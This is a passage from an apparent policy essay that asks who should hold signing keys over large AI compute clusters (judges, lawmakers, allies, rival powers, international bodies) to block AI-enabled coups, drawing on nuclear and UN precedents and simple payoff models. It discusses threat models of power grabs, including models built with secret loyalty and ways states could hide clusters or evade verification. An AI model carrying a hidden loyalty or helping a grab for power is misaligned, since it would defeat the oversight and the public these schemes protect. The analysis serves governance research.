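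Lawmakers also depend on the executive for secret information. American presidents brief eight congressional leaders, four from each party, on the most sensitive covert operations, but those leaders cannot veto one. The Anthropic case shows that a duty to inform Congress may achieve little. One of the laws Hegseth used required him to tell congressional committees which milder measures he had considered and why they wouldn't work. Lin found that he had sent six identical notices that included none of this, and Congress did not ask for more. If lawmakers held a key, they could refuse to sign until they had an answer.

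### Who would find a judge in the way

A judge's key adds the most protection against a company chief, who doesn't appoint or pay judges and can't easily tell them that national security requires their signature. It also helps against a head of government who wants to act quickly, especially when the request is plainly illegal, such as a request for a model that will obey unlawful orders against citizens. An opposition lawmaker's key adds further protection against a head of government, because the lawmaker stands to lose power in a coup and will be suspicious of the claims that judges tend to accept.

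Keys held by courts and legislatures offer little protection against a leader who can wait. Governments in Hungary and Poland packed their courts within a few years, and a leader whose party wins large enough majorities can change the law that created the keys. Judges and lawmakers are also no better than other keyholders at detecting a model's secret loyalty.

Courts and legislatures protect people in other countries least. Judges and lawmakers, like other domestic keyholders, may willingly approve their own country's bid for dominance. The foreigners it threatens could not vote against the lawmakers and would have no one to speak for them at a secret hearing.

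## Should allied states hold a veto over another country's compute?

The main argument for giving a key to an allied state is that even a leader with enough time to replace judges and change laws at home cannot appoint the ally's government or send police to arrest its officials. A foreign official also risks much less than a domestic one by refusing to support a coup that seems to have succeeded.

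An ally also has reasons to approve ordinary work. Its companies and hospitals use models that run on the host's clusters, so blocking that work would hurt its own people.

The argument against an allied key is based on the same ties. An ally may depend on the host for defense, trade and access to AI, and the host can threaten to withdraw any of them. The host's voters may also see the veto as foreign rule. Governments faced both problems when they shared control of nuclear weapons and air strikes.

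### Thor missiles in Britain

Between 1958 and 1963, Britain's Royal Air Force operated 60 American Thor missiles with nuclear warheads. The two governments had agreed that any launch would need a joint decision. A British officer's key started the launch, and an American officer's key armed the warhead.

Neither Britain nor the United States could fire a nuclear-armed Thor missile alone. But Britain had bombers carrying its own nuclear bombs, and the United States had a much larger arsenal elsewhere, so either could have started a nuclear war without the other's key. Similarly, if compute keys covered only some of a country's large clusters, it could use the rest without its allies' keys.

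Neither government ever asked the other to agree to a launch. They came closest during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the RAF readied 59 of the missiles. That year the United States told Britain it would stop supporting the missiles in 1964, and Britain retired them early.

When the United States deployed cruise missiles in Britain in the 1980s, it promised that the two governments would decide jointly whether to use them, but it gave Britain no physical key. Margaret Thatcher's government said it could have had a key by buying the missiles, but it chose not to.

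### NATO's shared bombs

The United States keeps roughly 100 nuclear bombs at bases in Europe, and in a war, pilots from some of the host countries would drop them. In 1960, members of Congress found American bombs loaded on German aircraft, with a single American sentry guarding them. President Kennedy ordered permissive action links for such weapons in 1962, so that nobody could use them without an American code.

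A country that hosts American nuclear bombs can refuse to fly the mission, but it can't use the bombs without the American code. The United States can act alone with its own aircraft, submarines and missiles. NATO's 1962 guidelines promised the allies consultation if time and circumstances permitted, which is much weaker than a veto. No American president has ever asked a host to drop one of the bombs.

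A host that wants an ally's approval may be able to go around the ally's leader or wait for a new one. During the Cuban missile crisis, Canadian Prime Minister John Diefenbaker took about two days to approve the higher alert that Washington wanted for the two countries' joint air defenses. By then, his defense minister had quietly put the forces on alert. Diefenbaker also delayed accepting American nuclear warheads for missiles that Canada had bought. In January 1963 the U.S. State Department publicly contradicted his account of the warhead talks, and his government, already divided over the issue, fell within a week. His successor accepted the warheads.

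### A veto on paper

None of these arrangements let an ally lock weapons kept inside the United States. The closest precedent is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill promised that neither country would use the atomic bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. Britain consented in July 1945, a month before the bombing of Hiroshima.

The agreement was secret, and leading senators were appalled when they learned in 1947 that a foreign government had a veto over American weapons. Britain, which needed American economic aid at the time, gave up the veto in January 1948. This episode is good evidence for the worry about foreign rule, although the senators might have been less shocked if the agreement had been public from the start.

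### Bosnia, where a keyholder refused

During the war in Bosnia, NATO aircraft could bomb to protect areas that the United Nations had declared safe, but only if both organizations agreed. The secretary-general, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, at first decided for the UN, and later delegated some decisions to his envoy, Yasushi Akashi. In April 1994 Akashi refused NATO's request for air strikes around the town of Gorazde.

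In May 1995 both organizations approved strikes on ammunition stores near Pale, the Bosnian Serb headquarters. Bosnian Serb forces responded by taking more than 300 peacekeepers hostage and chaining some to likely targets. In July the same forces attacked Srebrenica. The Dutch peacekeepers there asked repeatedly for air support, but UN commanders refused or delayed it. When aircraft attacked on July 11, the Serbs threatened to kill captured Dutch soldiers, and the strikes stopped. Serb forces took the town and murdered about 8,000 men and boys.

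The UN could not bomb alone because it had no aircraft. NATO could have, since no physical lock stopped it, but Britain, France and other members had soldiers on the ground who would have suffered the reprisals. After Srebrenica, Boutros-Ghali moved the UN key from Akashi to the military commander. In late August, a shell killed 43 people at a Sarajevo market. By then, peacekeepers had left the most exposed positions. A British general turned the UN key, and NATO began a sustained bombing campaign within two days.

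The UN's refusals contributed to the disaster at Srebrenica. An ally that refuses a compute job could likewise block a country's defense against a cyberattack. The hostage-taking also shows that a third party can control a keyholder's decisions by threatening its people. An ally with thousands of soldiers on the host's bases, or under the host's protection, is similarly vulnerable.

### How allies read the June 2026 suspension

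The American order that took Anthropic's two newest models offline in June reminded allies how much they depend on one government. French politicians across the spectrum called for more technological independence. Christakis quotes several of them in *The Anthropic episode*. The MP Philippe Latombe called the order a "kill switch", Bruno Retailleau warned that a dependent nation can be unplugged overnight, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon spoke of a digital colony. A European Commission spokesperson also saw a need for more sovereignty, but said measures should not discriminate against partners.

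Christakis, who studies AI law at the University of Grenoble Alpes, argues that the order was not aimed at Europe. Americans lost the models too, and officials had first asked Anthropic to withdraw them voluntarily for everybody, according to press reports. He thinks the officials then singled out foreigners because export controls were the strongest law they could use immediately. Emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad, and the Defense Production Act is better suited to ordering production than to stopping it.

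He still criticizes the order because Washington did not consult or even warn its allies, although Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release. The order also denied the model to a British or French expert defending a hospital, but did not apply to an American criminal.

Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, draws a harsher lesson from the episode. She thinks it showed allies that Washington can use access to AI as a tool of foreign policy, acting alone, with immediate worldwide effect and no real recourse for them. Christakis is probably right about the motive, but he and Rostoum agree that allies are dependent. That dependence matters more for an allied keyholder, because a government that can lose its best cyber-defense tools within hours will think carefully before refusing to sign.

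An allied key would not have prevented the suspension, because a power to refuse jobs can't keep a model running. Allies that fear losing access would instead need a say in whether to extend emergency stops.

### Britain debates its own switch

On June 16, four days after the order, the House of Commons debated the Labour MP Alex Sobel's clause on emergency AI shutdowns. Labour, Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent MPs supported it, according to UK Parliament. The clause would apply only to emergencies involving a risk of catastrophe, such as large-scale disruption of essential services, and would require data centers to install the necessary equipment and hold regular drills.

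Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) shows that some MPs were at least as worried about losing foreign technology as about blocking it. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, said Amazon and Microsoft hold 70% to 80% of Britain's public cloud market. She cited the loss of Fable 5 when she asked how the government would prevent a foreign decision from derailing its digital plans.

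In the House of Lords, Tim Clement-Jones proposed a similar power and called it a "vital safety net" (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The government rejected the idea on September 11. The Cabinet Office said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI*). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in the BBC report excerpted by Slashdot that a country with such a switch would still be "steamrolled by the super intelligences created in the US".

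This is a strong objection to a switch that works only inside Britain. Such a switch might limit damage to British hospitals and power stations, but it would not stop a dangerous training run in Texas. The same reasoning supports an allied key, which would act on the cluster itself.

The government has not asked for such a key, but it has since sought more powers abroad. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a government clause from October that would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the government's amendment of October 19 more modestly, as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and stop them from recurring. MPs were still voting on changes to the bill on November 24 (Ayes and Noes,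 *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)*, 2026). Inspections would help an ally judge a request, but Britain would struggle to enforce them against an American company that Washington had told not to cooperate.

### What allies could offer for a key

A host government has little reason to share control of its compute unless it gets something in return. Belfield describes a possible bargain in which the United States and its allies would build frontier AI together with private companies. The allies could help pay for clusters that may cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan have essential parts of the chip supply chain, Britain and Canada have researchers, and Canada, France and Scandinavia have plentiful energy.

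Belfield ranks this partnership against a purely private project and a purely national one. He puts it first for legitimacy, safety and peacefulness, least prone to misuse, second for security and last for feasibility. A leader who needed several governments to take part would find it hard to plan a surprise attack in secret. The members would also have to tell one another when a training run would start, how long it would last, and what compute and data it would use, which is much of what a keyholder needs to know.

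But the allies in Belfield's proposal would not hold keys. He considers unanimous decisions, majority votes and votes weighted by contribution, and expects the United States to reject them all because it would fear deadlock or being outvoted. The United States would decide after informing or consulting its allies, who could object and could leave if their objections failed. The clusters would be in the United States, under American guard.

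Leaving is a slow and costly kind of veto. An ally can stop paying, or stop supplying equipment for the next cluster, but the existing chips will keep working. The threat of leaving could therefore discourage a project that takes years, though it would not stop a coup that takes a week.

The allies would have more to bargain with if they had their own frontier AI. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that middle powers pool their computing power, researchers and data. It estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%. Members would share the costs and benefits, and governments would oversee appointed managers who could act quickly.

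The plan may be harder to afford than it looks. The EU has committed more than €20 billion to AI infrastructure, including five sites that should each have over 100,000 chips by 2027, but Abecassis and colleagues project that a single leading cluster will cost about $21 billion by 2028. They also count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as having ties outside the United States and China, but that figure includes people from other countries who now work in America, and many of them may not want to leave.

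The blueprint's greatest weakness as a source of independence is that the chips would still be American, at least at first. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that their plan assumes continued access to them. They don't propose giving allies a key to American clusters, but a successful partnership could offer an exchange in which each side holds a key to the other's largest clusters. American voters might accept that more easily than a one-way veto.

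Allies could also host some of the clusters. An American company's data center in Norway needs Norwegian land, electricity and police protection, so Norway already has a crude veto over it. Thor and the shared NATO bombs suggest that the United States will let allies physically control hardware on their own territory. However, a plotter could avoid an ally's veto by using the clusters at home.

### When an ally would really refuse

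Suppose an ally thinks there is a probability *p* that a job is part of a power grab. A successful grab would cost it *H*, refusing would stop the grab with probability *q*, and refusing would also cost it *C* in retaliation and delayed work. The ally gains by refusing only if

*p* × *q* × *H* > *C*.

If *H* is 100, *C* is 20 and refusing is certain to stop the grab, the ally should refuse once it is more than 20% sure that the request is dangerous. If the host could probably use another cluster instead, so that *q* is 0.25, the ally would have to be more than 80% sure. If the threatened retaliation is also much worse, raising *C* to 30, the ally should sign even if it is certain that the request is dangerous. The numbers are invented, but they show why an ally's signature is worth much less if the keys cover only part of the host's compute.

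Cost and benefit differ greatly between requests.

| Request | Ally's likely answer |
|---|---|
| A company chief seeks power against the wishes of the host government | Refuses, since the host would be grateful |
| A head of government prepares a coup, and the evidence is clear | Refuses, if other allies do the same |
| The same leader asks again after the army has accepted the coup | Uncertain, because the ally must now deal with the new rulers |
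| The host says the job is urgent for a war the ally is also fighting | Signs |
| The host seeks dominance over a rival they both fear | Signs, perhaps gladly |
| The host seeks dominance over the ally itself | Wants to refuse, but faces the strongest threats |

An allied key is therefore most useful against a domestic coup in its early stages. It gives little protection to countries outside the alliance, because the ally may share in the gains from dominating them.

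It also matters which allies hold the veto. Belfield points out that East Asian allies rely on the United States for defense against China, and doubts that Britain or France could replace that protection. Refusing the United States would therefore be especially risky for the countries with some of the most valuable technology to bargain with, above all Taiwan. France has its own nuclear weapons and would be harder to threaten, but it has less control over the supply of chips.

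Designers could reduce the pressure on any one country by giving a single allied key to three states, two of which must agree to use it. A plotter would then have to win over two governments, and one stubborn ally couldn't block everything. Some signature schemes can also hide which states signed, making it harder for the host to punish those that refused. This secrecy would also make it harder for voters to hold their governments to account, so the votes should probably become public after a few years.

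Nothing physically enforced Britain's veto under the Quebec Agreement, and Britain lost it in 1948 by agreeing to a new text. The chips themselves should require an ally's key, and the host should need the ally's signature to change that requirement. The host could still press the ally to sign away its key, as happened with Britain's veto, but the ally would have time to object in public before a plotter could use the cluster without the key.

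## Should rival great powers hold keys to each other's compute?

An ally may gladly approve a job meant to help its partner dominate a shared enemy, but the enemy would not. If China held a key to the largest American clusters and the United States held one to China's, each would need its main rival's consent for the jobs that rival has most reason to fear. A great power is also hard to threaten, because it has its own army and chips.

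A rival is less reliable as a check against a coup in the host country. Although it has no loyalty to the plotters and risks little by refusing them, it might welcome a coup that left the host divided or put a friendlier leader in charge.

Neither the United States nor China has proposed giving the other keys to its compute. In September 2026 they agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. Neither promised inspections or vetoes in the announcements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, President Trump vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI (Castillo and Kurtenbach, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, 2026). Xi Jinping called for the technology to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*,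 2026).

### What a rival gains by refusing

A rival may benefit from the delay when the host's clusters stop, while an ally's companies and hospitals suffer. The rival can also always claim to fear a military use. The host could discourage some of this by refusing the rival's jobs in return. But the United States has about five times as much AI compute as China, so a freeze on both sides would idle far more American chips than Chinese ones, and a country that is behind might even welcome it.

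Each request also gives the rival information about the code and data. The rival could sign the request and then use the same methods at home.

The rival can also trade its signature for concessions. It might approve a harmless medical project only after the host lowers a tariff or allows more chip exports. It could approve a dangerous job, too, if the host offers enough in return.

### When each side would rather hide a cluster

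Suppose two states agree to hold keys to each other's compute. Each must either put all its large clusters under the agreement or secretly build one outside it. The scores below are made up, and higher is better.

| What happens | Score |
|---|---|
| Both keep to the agreement | 6 each |
| One hides a cluster and the other misses it | 10 for the cheat, 0 for the other |
| One hides a cluster and the other finds it | 1 for the cheat, 2 for the other |
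| Both hide clusters and race | 2 each |

If *d* is the chance that a state finds its rival's hidden cluster, cheating against an honest rival is worth 10 × (1 − *d*) + 1 × *d*, or 10 − 9*d*. Honesty is worth 6, so it is the better choice only if *d* is above 4/9, or about 44%. Below that, each state does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both end up with 2, although both would prefer 6.

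When *d* is above 44%, the agreement can last, but it still depends on each state trusting the other. A state that is sure its rival is cheating should cheat too, because racing is worth 2 and staying honest is worth less. If *d* is 50%, a state should stay honest only if it is at least 67% confident that its rival is honest. If *d* is 80%, it needs to be only 11% confident.

Changing one score at a time shows what makes mutual keys more or less stable.

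| Change | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| None | 44% |
| Refusals and delays reduce the value of the agreement from 6 to 4 | 67% |
| A successful hidden cluster brings dominance worth 30 instead of 10 | 83% |
| Discovery leads to sabotage, so a failed cheat scores −5 instead of 1 | 27% |

A rival that refuses too much useful work therefore gives the host a reason to build in secret. That temptation grows as AI becomes more powerful, so an agreement that is stable today might fail when it matters most. A state that expects to win an open race, and values that at 7, would not sign the agreement at all, which is a serious obstacle to getting whichever country is ahead to join.

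### What a rival could check

The chance of detecting a hidden cluster depends mostly on its size. The largest sites are hard to hide. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) are unsure whether governments could easily find sites with 1,000 chips, and they expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find.

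Small clusters can still matter. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the new algorithms behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developing about half of them took less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Testing whether an idea works at scale takes many more chips, which makes the work easier to detect. But better algorithms could shrink the cluster that a cheating state has to hide.

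Scher lists 28 ways to check whether a country is secretly continuing AI research it has agreed to stop. They include rewards and asylum for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, foreign auditors stationed in AI companies, and AI tools that read a company's code and report only violations. Some of these methods are not ready to use. AI systems may soon do most of the research, and they are easier to copy and hide than human experts, but inspectors could monitor them much more closely than anyone would want to monitor people.

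Inspectors can learn much more at a site they know about. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors working alongside a company's staff could make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run. They could also limit how fast data moves between groups of chips, so the chips can run finished models but can't efficiently train a new one together. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought such a limit would need only minor changes to existing technology, although most of the methods they studied needed years of development.

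Secrecy is a harder problem. A rival could check a declared job by rerunning part of it, but only in a data center that both states trusted not to leak the code and data. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order", and even a perfect rerun would not reveal the job's purpose.

### The draft US-China agreement

A draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and their co-authors comes closer than any other detailed proposal to giving rival powers keys to each other's compute. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt progress toward superintelligence. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states and form its executive council, which could later admit other members. The council could act only by consensus, and either country could veto decisions by the technical body that runs the agreement.

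The draft bans training runs that require more than 10²⁴ calculations in total and leaves those below 10²² alone. For runs in between, American and Chinese inspectors at the training site must both approve in writing before work starts, and either side can refuse or demand changes. The technical body receives all the training code and has supervised access to the data, but inspectors cannot take any data or storage devices away.

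This is a real 2-of-2 rule, but it covers little of what someone plotting a coup would want to do. The draft bans training runs the size of DeepSeek-V3's, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, instead of letting the rival decide. Running existing models doesn't require approval for each job. Inspectors would monitor the chips mainly to make sure that nobody was training a forbidden model, which is much easier, according to the draft, than detecting dangerous uses of an existing one. A leader who already had an AI system good enough for a coup could run it without asking China. Foreign inspectors might also visit sensitive sites such as military data centers less often, and a head of government would probably prefer to use those sites.

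The inspectors' approval is also only a document, so a government could expel them and start training without it, although everyone would then know. The draft mentions hardware that would let the council disable chips remotely, but the council needs consensus, so the accused country could presumably prevent its use. China or the United States could likewise block a surprise inspection on its own territory. Each country would therefore also rely on its own intelligence services, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both countries.

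The authors concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They also accept that the agreement creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but they think the risk is smaller than if a private company were left to build superintelligence.

### Restraint through sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals can restrain each other without keys. If one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, others can sabotage the project. They might start with covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run and go as far as bombing the data center. Because each state expects this response, the threat should deter them all from trying. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes the position of the AI superpowers. To keep deterrence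 stable, it recommends that states make clear how they would escalate, build data centers far from cities, and let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

Sabotage and keys both let a rival stop the host's work, but sabotage doesn't require the host's cooperation or special chips. Monitoring gives a rival much less power than either, because it provides only information.

| The rival's power | What it can do | If the host goes ahead anyway |
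|---|---|---|
| Warning channel | Hear about incidents | The job runs |
| Monitoring | See some of what the chips are doing | The job runs, and the rival may know |
| Approval by inspectors | Refuse in writing | The job runs in open breach of the agreement |
| Key enforced by the chips | Withhold a signature | The job does not run unless the host defeats the lock |
| Sabotage | Damage the model or the cluster | The job may stop, at the risk of war |

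A rival with a key could quietly refuse one job and change its mind the next day. Bombing a data center destroys work that may have been harmless, and could start the war that the threat of bombing was supposed to prevent. That threat is also credible only when the rival itself is in danger. China would be unlikely to risk war to protect the American constitution, so the threat of sabotage offers Americans little protection against a coup.

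Mutual keys and the threat of sabotage could work together. In the payoff example, the threat lowered the chance of detection needed for mutual keys from 44% to 27%. Goldstein and Salib instead propose that both countries jointly back the world's best AI lab, which would bring them closer to pooling their compute under an international body.

### Four powers in Germany

After Germany's defeat in 1945, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France governed it through an Allied Control Council. Decisions about the whole country required all four to agree, as in a 4-of-4 key scheme, but each power could act alone in its own occupation zone.

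France blocked the creation of central German administrations almost from the start, so not all the obstruction was Soviet. Later the four occupying powers failed to agree on a new currency, partly because they could not settle who would print it. The Americans had been secretly printing banknotes since late 1947, in case the talks failed. In March 1948 the Soviet commander walked out, and the Allied Control Council stopped working. The Western powers issued their new currency in June, and the Soviet Union blockaded the western part of Berlin.

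Governments under mutual keys would have similar opportunities, since each would keep its own clusters, engineers and police. If a rival's refusals became too frustrating, a government could secretly prepare an alternative and then leave the arrangement.

Some narrower arrangements survived. The four powers kept guarding Spandau prison together until its last inmate, Rudolf Hess, died in 1987. Western governments had wanted to release him years earlier, but the Soviet Union refused. Officers from the four powers also kept coordinating flights over Berlin until 1990, presumably because they all wanted to avoid collisions. Mutual keys would probably also last longer if they covered only a few computing jobs that both sides feared.

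### The veto in the Security Council

The UN Security Council has lasted since 1946, partly because it demands less of the great powers. A substantive decision needs nine of its 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution deploring its invasion of Ukraine. The veto stopped the Council from acting, but no other member could veto Russia's use of its army. The council in MIRI's draft would be just as weak if one of its two founders were the suspect. A key enforced by the chips, however, would let the rival veto the use of the host's own machines.

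A veto can also become something to trade, as it did in the Security Council. In January 1997 China vetoed a mission to observe the ceasefire in Guatemala, which had diplomatic relations with Taiwan. China relented ten days later, after talks with Guatemala's government.

In the Security Council, staying away does not count as a veto. The Soviet Union was boycotting meetings in June 1950, so it could not stop the Council from calling for the defense of South Korea. A rival whose compute key carries a veto, by contrast, could block a job by not answering. Designers could treat silence as consent after a deadline, but then a plotter could get approval by cutting off the rival's communications.

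### When two rulers help each other

Countries can be rivals while their rulers share an interest in staying in power. In 1849 Tsar Nicholas I sent nearly 200,000 soldiers to help the Austrian emperor crush a revolution in Hungary, partly because he feared it would spread to Poland. Five years later, Austria was threatening to join Russia's enemies in the Crimean War.

Mutual keys could support a similar bargain. Each ruler would approve the AI the other needed to watch opponents or replace disloyal soldiers. The keys would help enforce the deal, since either ruler could stop signing if the other broke it. Because every job would have the required foreign signature, the scheme would appear to be working.

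Trump and Xi were warm toward each other in Shenzhen while disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). This isn't evidence of a bargain to help each other, and friendly relations between nuclear powers have obvious benefits. But designers can't assume that two governments will refuse to help each other's leaders just because they compete over chips.

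Collusion is most dangerous where a ruler already controls the domestic keyholders. China's Communist Party controls the courts and the army and has great power over companies, so the American keyholder might be the only one a Chinese leader could not order to sign. In the United States, a rival's key would add protection only if a president also needed signatures from a court, the opposition or someone else who would lose from the collusion.

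Giving the rival one of several foreign keys would make its refusals less damaging. Suppose a job needed signatures from two of three outsiders: an ally, a neutral state and the rival. The rival could not block work alone, but the ally and the neutral state could approve the host's bid for dominance over the rival. The rival would therefore probably demand a full veto before offering the host one in return. The host could more easily accept a veto over a short list of jobs, such as the largest training runs and new military configurations, than over everything its clusters do.

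## Can international organizations be trusted as custodians?

A rival government would use its key in its own interest. An international organization is supposed to have no country to favor, and governments already rely on such bodies to inspect reactors and check that states destroy their chemical weapons. But the organization's money, offices and staff come from the states it would sometimes have to refuse.

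Since 2019, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has owned a sensitive asset, a reserve of reactor fuel for countries that lose their normal supply. Kazakhstan stores and guards the fuel, so the agency's control still depends on a government.

### Three signatures a week

In *d/acc*, an essay on technologies that favor defense, Buterin (2025) proposes putting a trusted chip in industrial AI hardware. The chip would let the hardware keep running only if it received weekly signatures from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which would need to have no military ties. Consumer devices would be exempt.

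The same signatures would work on every device, so the organizations could not keep one cluster running without keeping all the others running. To rule out private deals, the chips could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that is very hard to alter.

Buterin would prefer to make people legally liable for the damage their AI does, and would add the signatures only if liability weren't enough. The aim would be to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two if AI close to superintelligence began to look catastrophic. He thinks militaries are most likely to cause such a disaster, and notes that safety laws normally exempt them.

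The all-or-none rule makes such exemptions difficult. It also keeps the bodies from favoring one company or country over another. Someone who captured all three could only leave everything running or turn everything off, which protects well against keyholders who want to use the chips themselves.

The rule offers almost no protection against a power grab by anyone else. A company chief building secret loyalty into a model, or a president replacing officials with obedient AI, would use chips that the three bodies approve every week along with everyone else's. Even if the bodies found out, their only remedy would be a general shutdown, which could take up to a week. Soldiers who seized a data center could keep it running with the public signatures.

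A shutdown might even help some plotters. Existing chips lack this lock, so a government that had collected enough of them would become relatively stronger once newer clusters were shut down. Buterin describes the scheme as a stopgap, because he expects that within about five years a laptop will be able to do what a supercomputer does now.

### An organization that keeps the chips

A more ambitious plan would create an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR), which would control the clusters instead of only signing for them. The plan exists only as a draft. Member states would concentrate most frontier compute in a few secure sites, starting with the largest existing training centers. Anyone doing AI research above a set amount of compute would have to do it at these sites, and the limit would fall as algorithms improved.

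The organization would develop the most advanced models and monitor all their contact with the outside world. Governments could use the models for approved purposes and would later regain control of more chips, under quotas that took account of population and need. The organization itself could use advanced AI only for a few tasks, such as making AI safer and improving defenses against cyberattacks and pandemics.

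The organization's government would at first resemble that of the European Coal and Steel Community, which six countries founded in 1951. A strong executive would make decisions quickly, a council of governments would check it, and a parliament could dismiss it. Member states would appoint the leaders for fixed terms. A state that broke the rules could lose access to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to computing power in general. Each harsher penalty would require more votes.

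The members would keep separate ways to stop the organization. A minority of members, perhaps 30%, could switch off the chips remotely or impose a pause in AI development. As a last resort, a state with suitable weapons could destroy the sites, which would be located far from cities for that reason.

In an organization with 40 equal members, any 12 could use the off-switch, so a plotter would have to win over or silence 29 to prevent its use. This is strong protection against someone hijacking the organization, provided the members notice in time. But the executive could start work without their signatures, and an executive planning a power grab would already have lawful control of most of the world's best AI. The draft would be safer if the chips also needed the members' approval to keep running.

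States could also abuse the off-switch. A great power that enough other states depend on could assemble 12 votes and threaten a shutdown to win unrelated concessions.

The Coal and Steel Community suggests that an international custodian could be set up quickly, since its institutions were working about two years after France proposed it. The precedent is less encouraging about how much power a custodian would have. The Community regulated mines and steelworks but didn't own them, and when its executive asked for emergency production quotas during the coal crisis of 1959, the member governments refused.

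### The promise in Article 100

Both plans depend on international officials who will refuse instructions from their own governments. Article 100 of the UN Charter bars UN staff from seeking or receiving instructions from any government and commits member states not to try to influence them. Other organizations have similar rules.

The United States tested the promise within a few years. In 1952 a Senate subcommittee and a federal grand jury questioned American UN employees about communism. Some refused to answer, citing their constitutional right against self-incrimination. The UN's secretary-general, Trygve Lie, asked three jurists for advice and then dismissed those who had refused. He also let the FBI question and fingerprint Americans inside the UN's headquarters.

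The UN's tribunal ruled for 11 of those dismissed in 1953, but the organization compensated them instead of reinstating them. Lie's successor, Dag Hammarskjöld, made the FBI leave the building that November. But President Truman had already ordered loyalty checks on Americans who worked for the UN or wanted to, and these continued until a federal court stopped them in 1986. A government that decides which of its citizens can work for an organization has less need to give them instructions.

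Some governments have kept power over their citizens who work for international organizations. The Soviet Union mostly lent its citizens to the UN for limited periods and took part of their salaries. In 2018 China detained Meng Hongwei, the president of the police organization Interpol, while he was visiting home. Interpol then received his resignation, and a Chinese court later imprisoned him for bribery. Meng was also a Chinese vice minister, and the charges may have been true, but Interpol, which is based in France, could do nothing for him once China had detained him.

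### How a third of the members removed a director

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks that states destroy their stockpiles. The members reappointed him unanimously in 2000. Two years later the United States, which paid 22% of the budget, accused him of mismanagement and demanded that he leave. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty. Inspections there would have complicated American plans for war.

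In April 2002 the members removed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Only a third of the organization's 145 members voted for his removal. Most of the others avoided taking sides, perhaps because opposing Washington would have hurt them more than losing him. A third of the members would also be enough to operate the IOCCR's off-switch.

An international labor tribunal ruled in July 2003 that Bustani's dismissal was unlawful and awarded him money. By then his replacement had been running the organization for a year. If the job had included holding a compute key, the replacement would have held it during that time.

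### The inspectors who said no

The IAEA faced similar pressure over Iraq and did not give way. American officials argued that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons program. On March 7, 2003, the agency's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of this. He also said that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. Vice President Dick Cheney said publicly that ElBaradei was wrong. After the invasion, American-led search teams found no active nuclear program.

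The United States later opposed a third term for ElBaradei, and American officials reportedly listened to his phone calls, looking for something to use against him. But other governments supported him, and he was reappointed in 2005. His findings were public and had turned out to be correct, which probably helped him, whereas the case against Bustani was based on complaints about management that few outsiders could judge.

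ElBaradei's honesty did not stop the war, which began 13 days after his report. The IAEA could only provide information, so the United States could ignore it. If he had held a compute key, a similar refusal would have had real force, but Washington would also have had a much stronger reason to remove him beforehand.

How an organization hires its staff matters too. An earlier group of UN inspectors in Iraq relied heavily on experts lent and paid by their governments. In 1999 newspapers reported that American intelligence had used the group's work to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. When the Security Council set up a replacement that year, it required the staff to be international civil servants bound by Article 100 of the UN Charter. Experts on large AI clusters are scarce, and most work for a few companies in one or two countries, so a compute body would be tempted to borrow them.

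### Sanctions on a court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague prosecutes war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. It has 125 member states, not including the United States. In February 2025 President Trump sanctioned the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan. Over the following months his administration also sanctioned judges and other prosecutors involved in cases about Afghanistan and Gaza. In August 2026 it sanctioned the court's president, Tomoko Akane of Japan, according to AFP's *ICC says US sanctions 'flagrant attack' on court independence* (2026).

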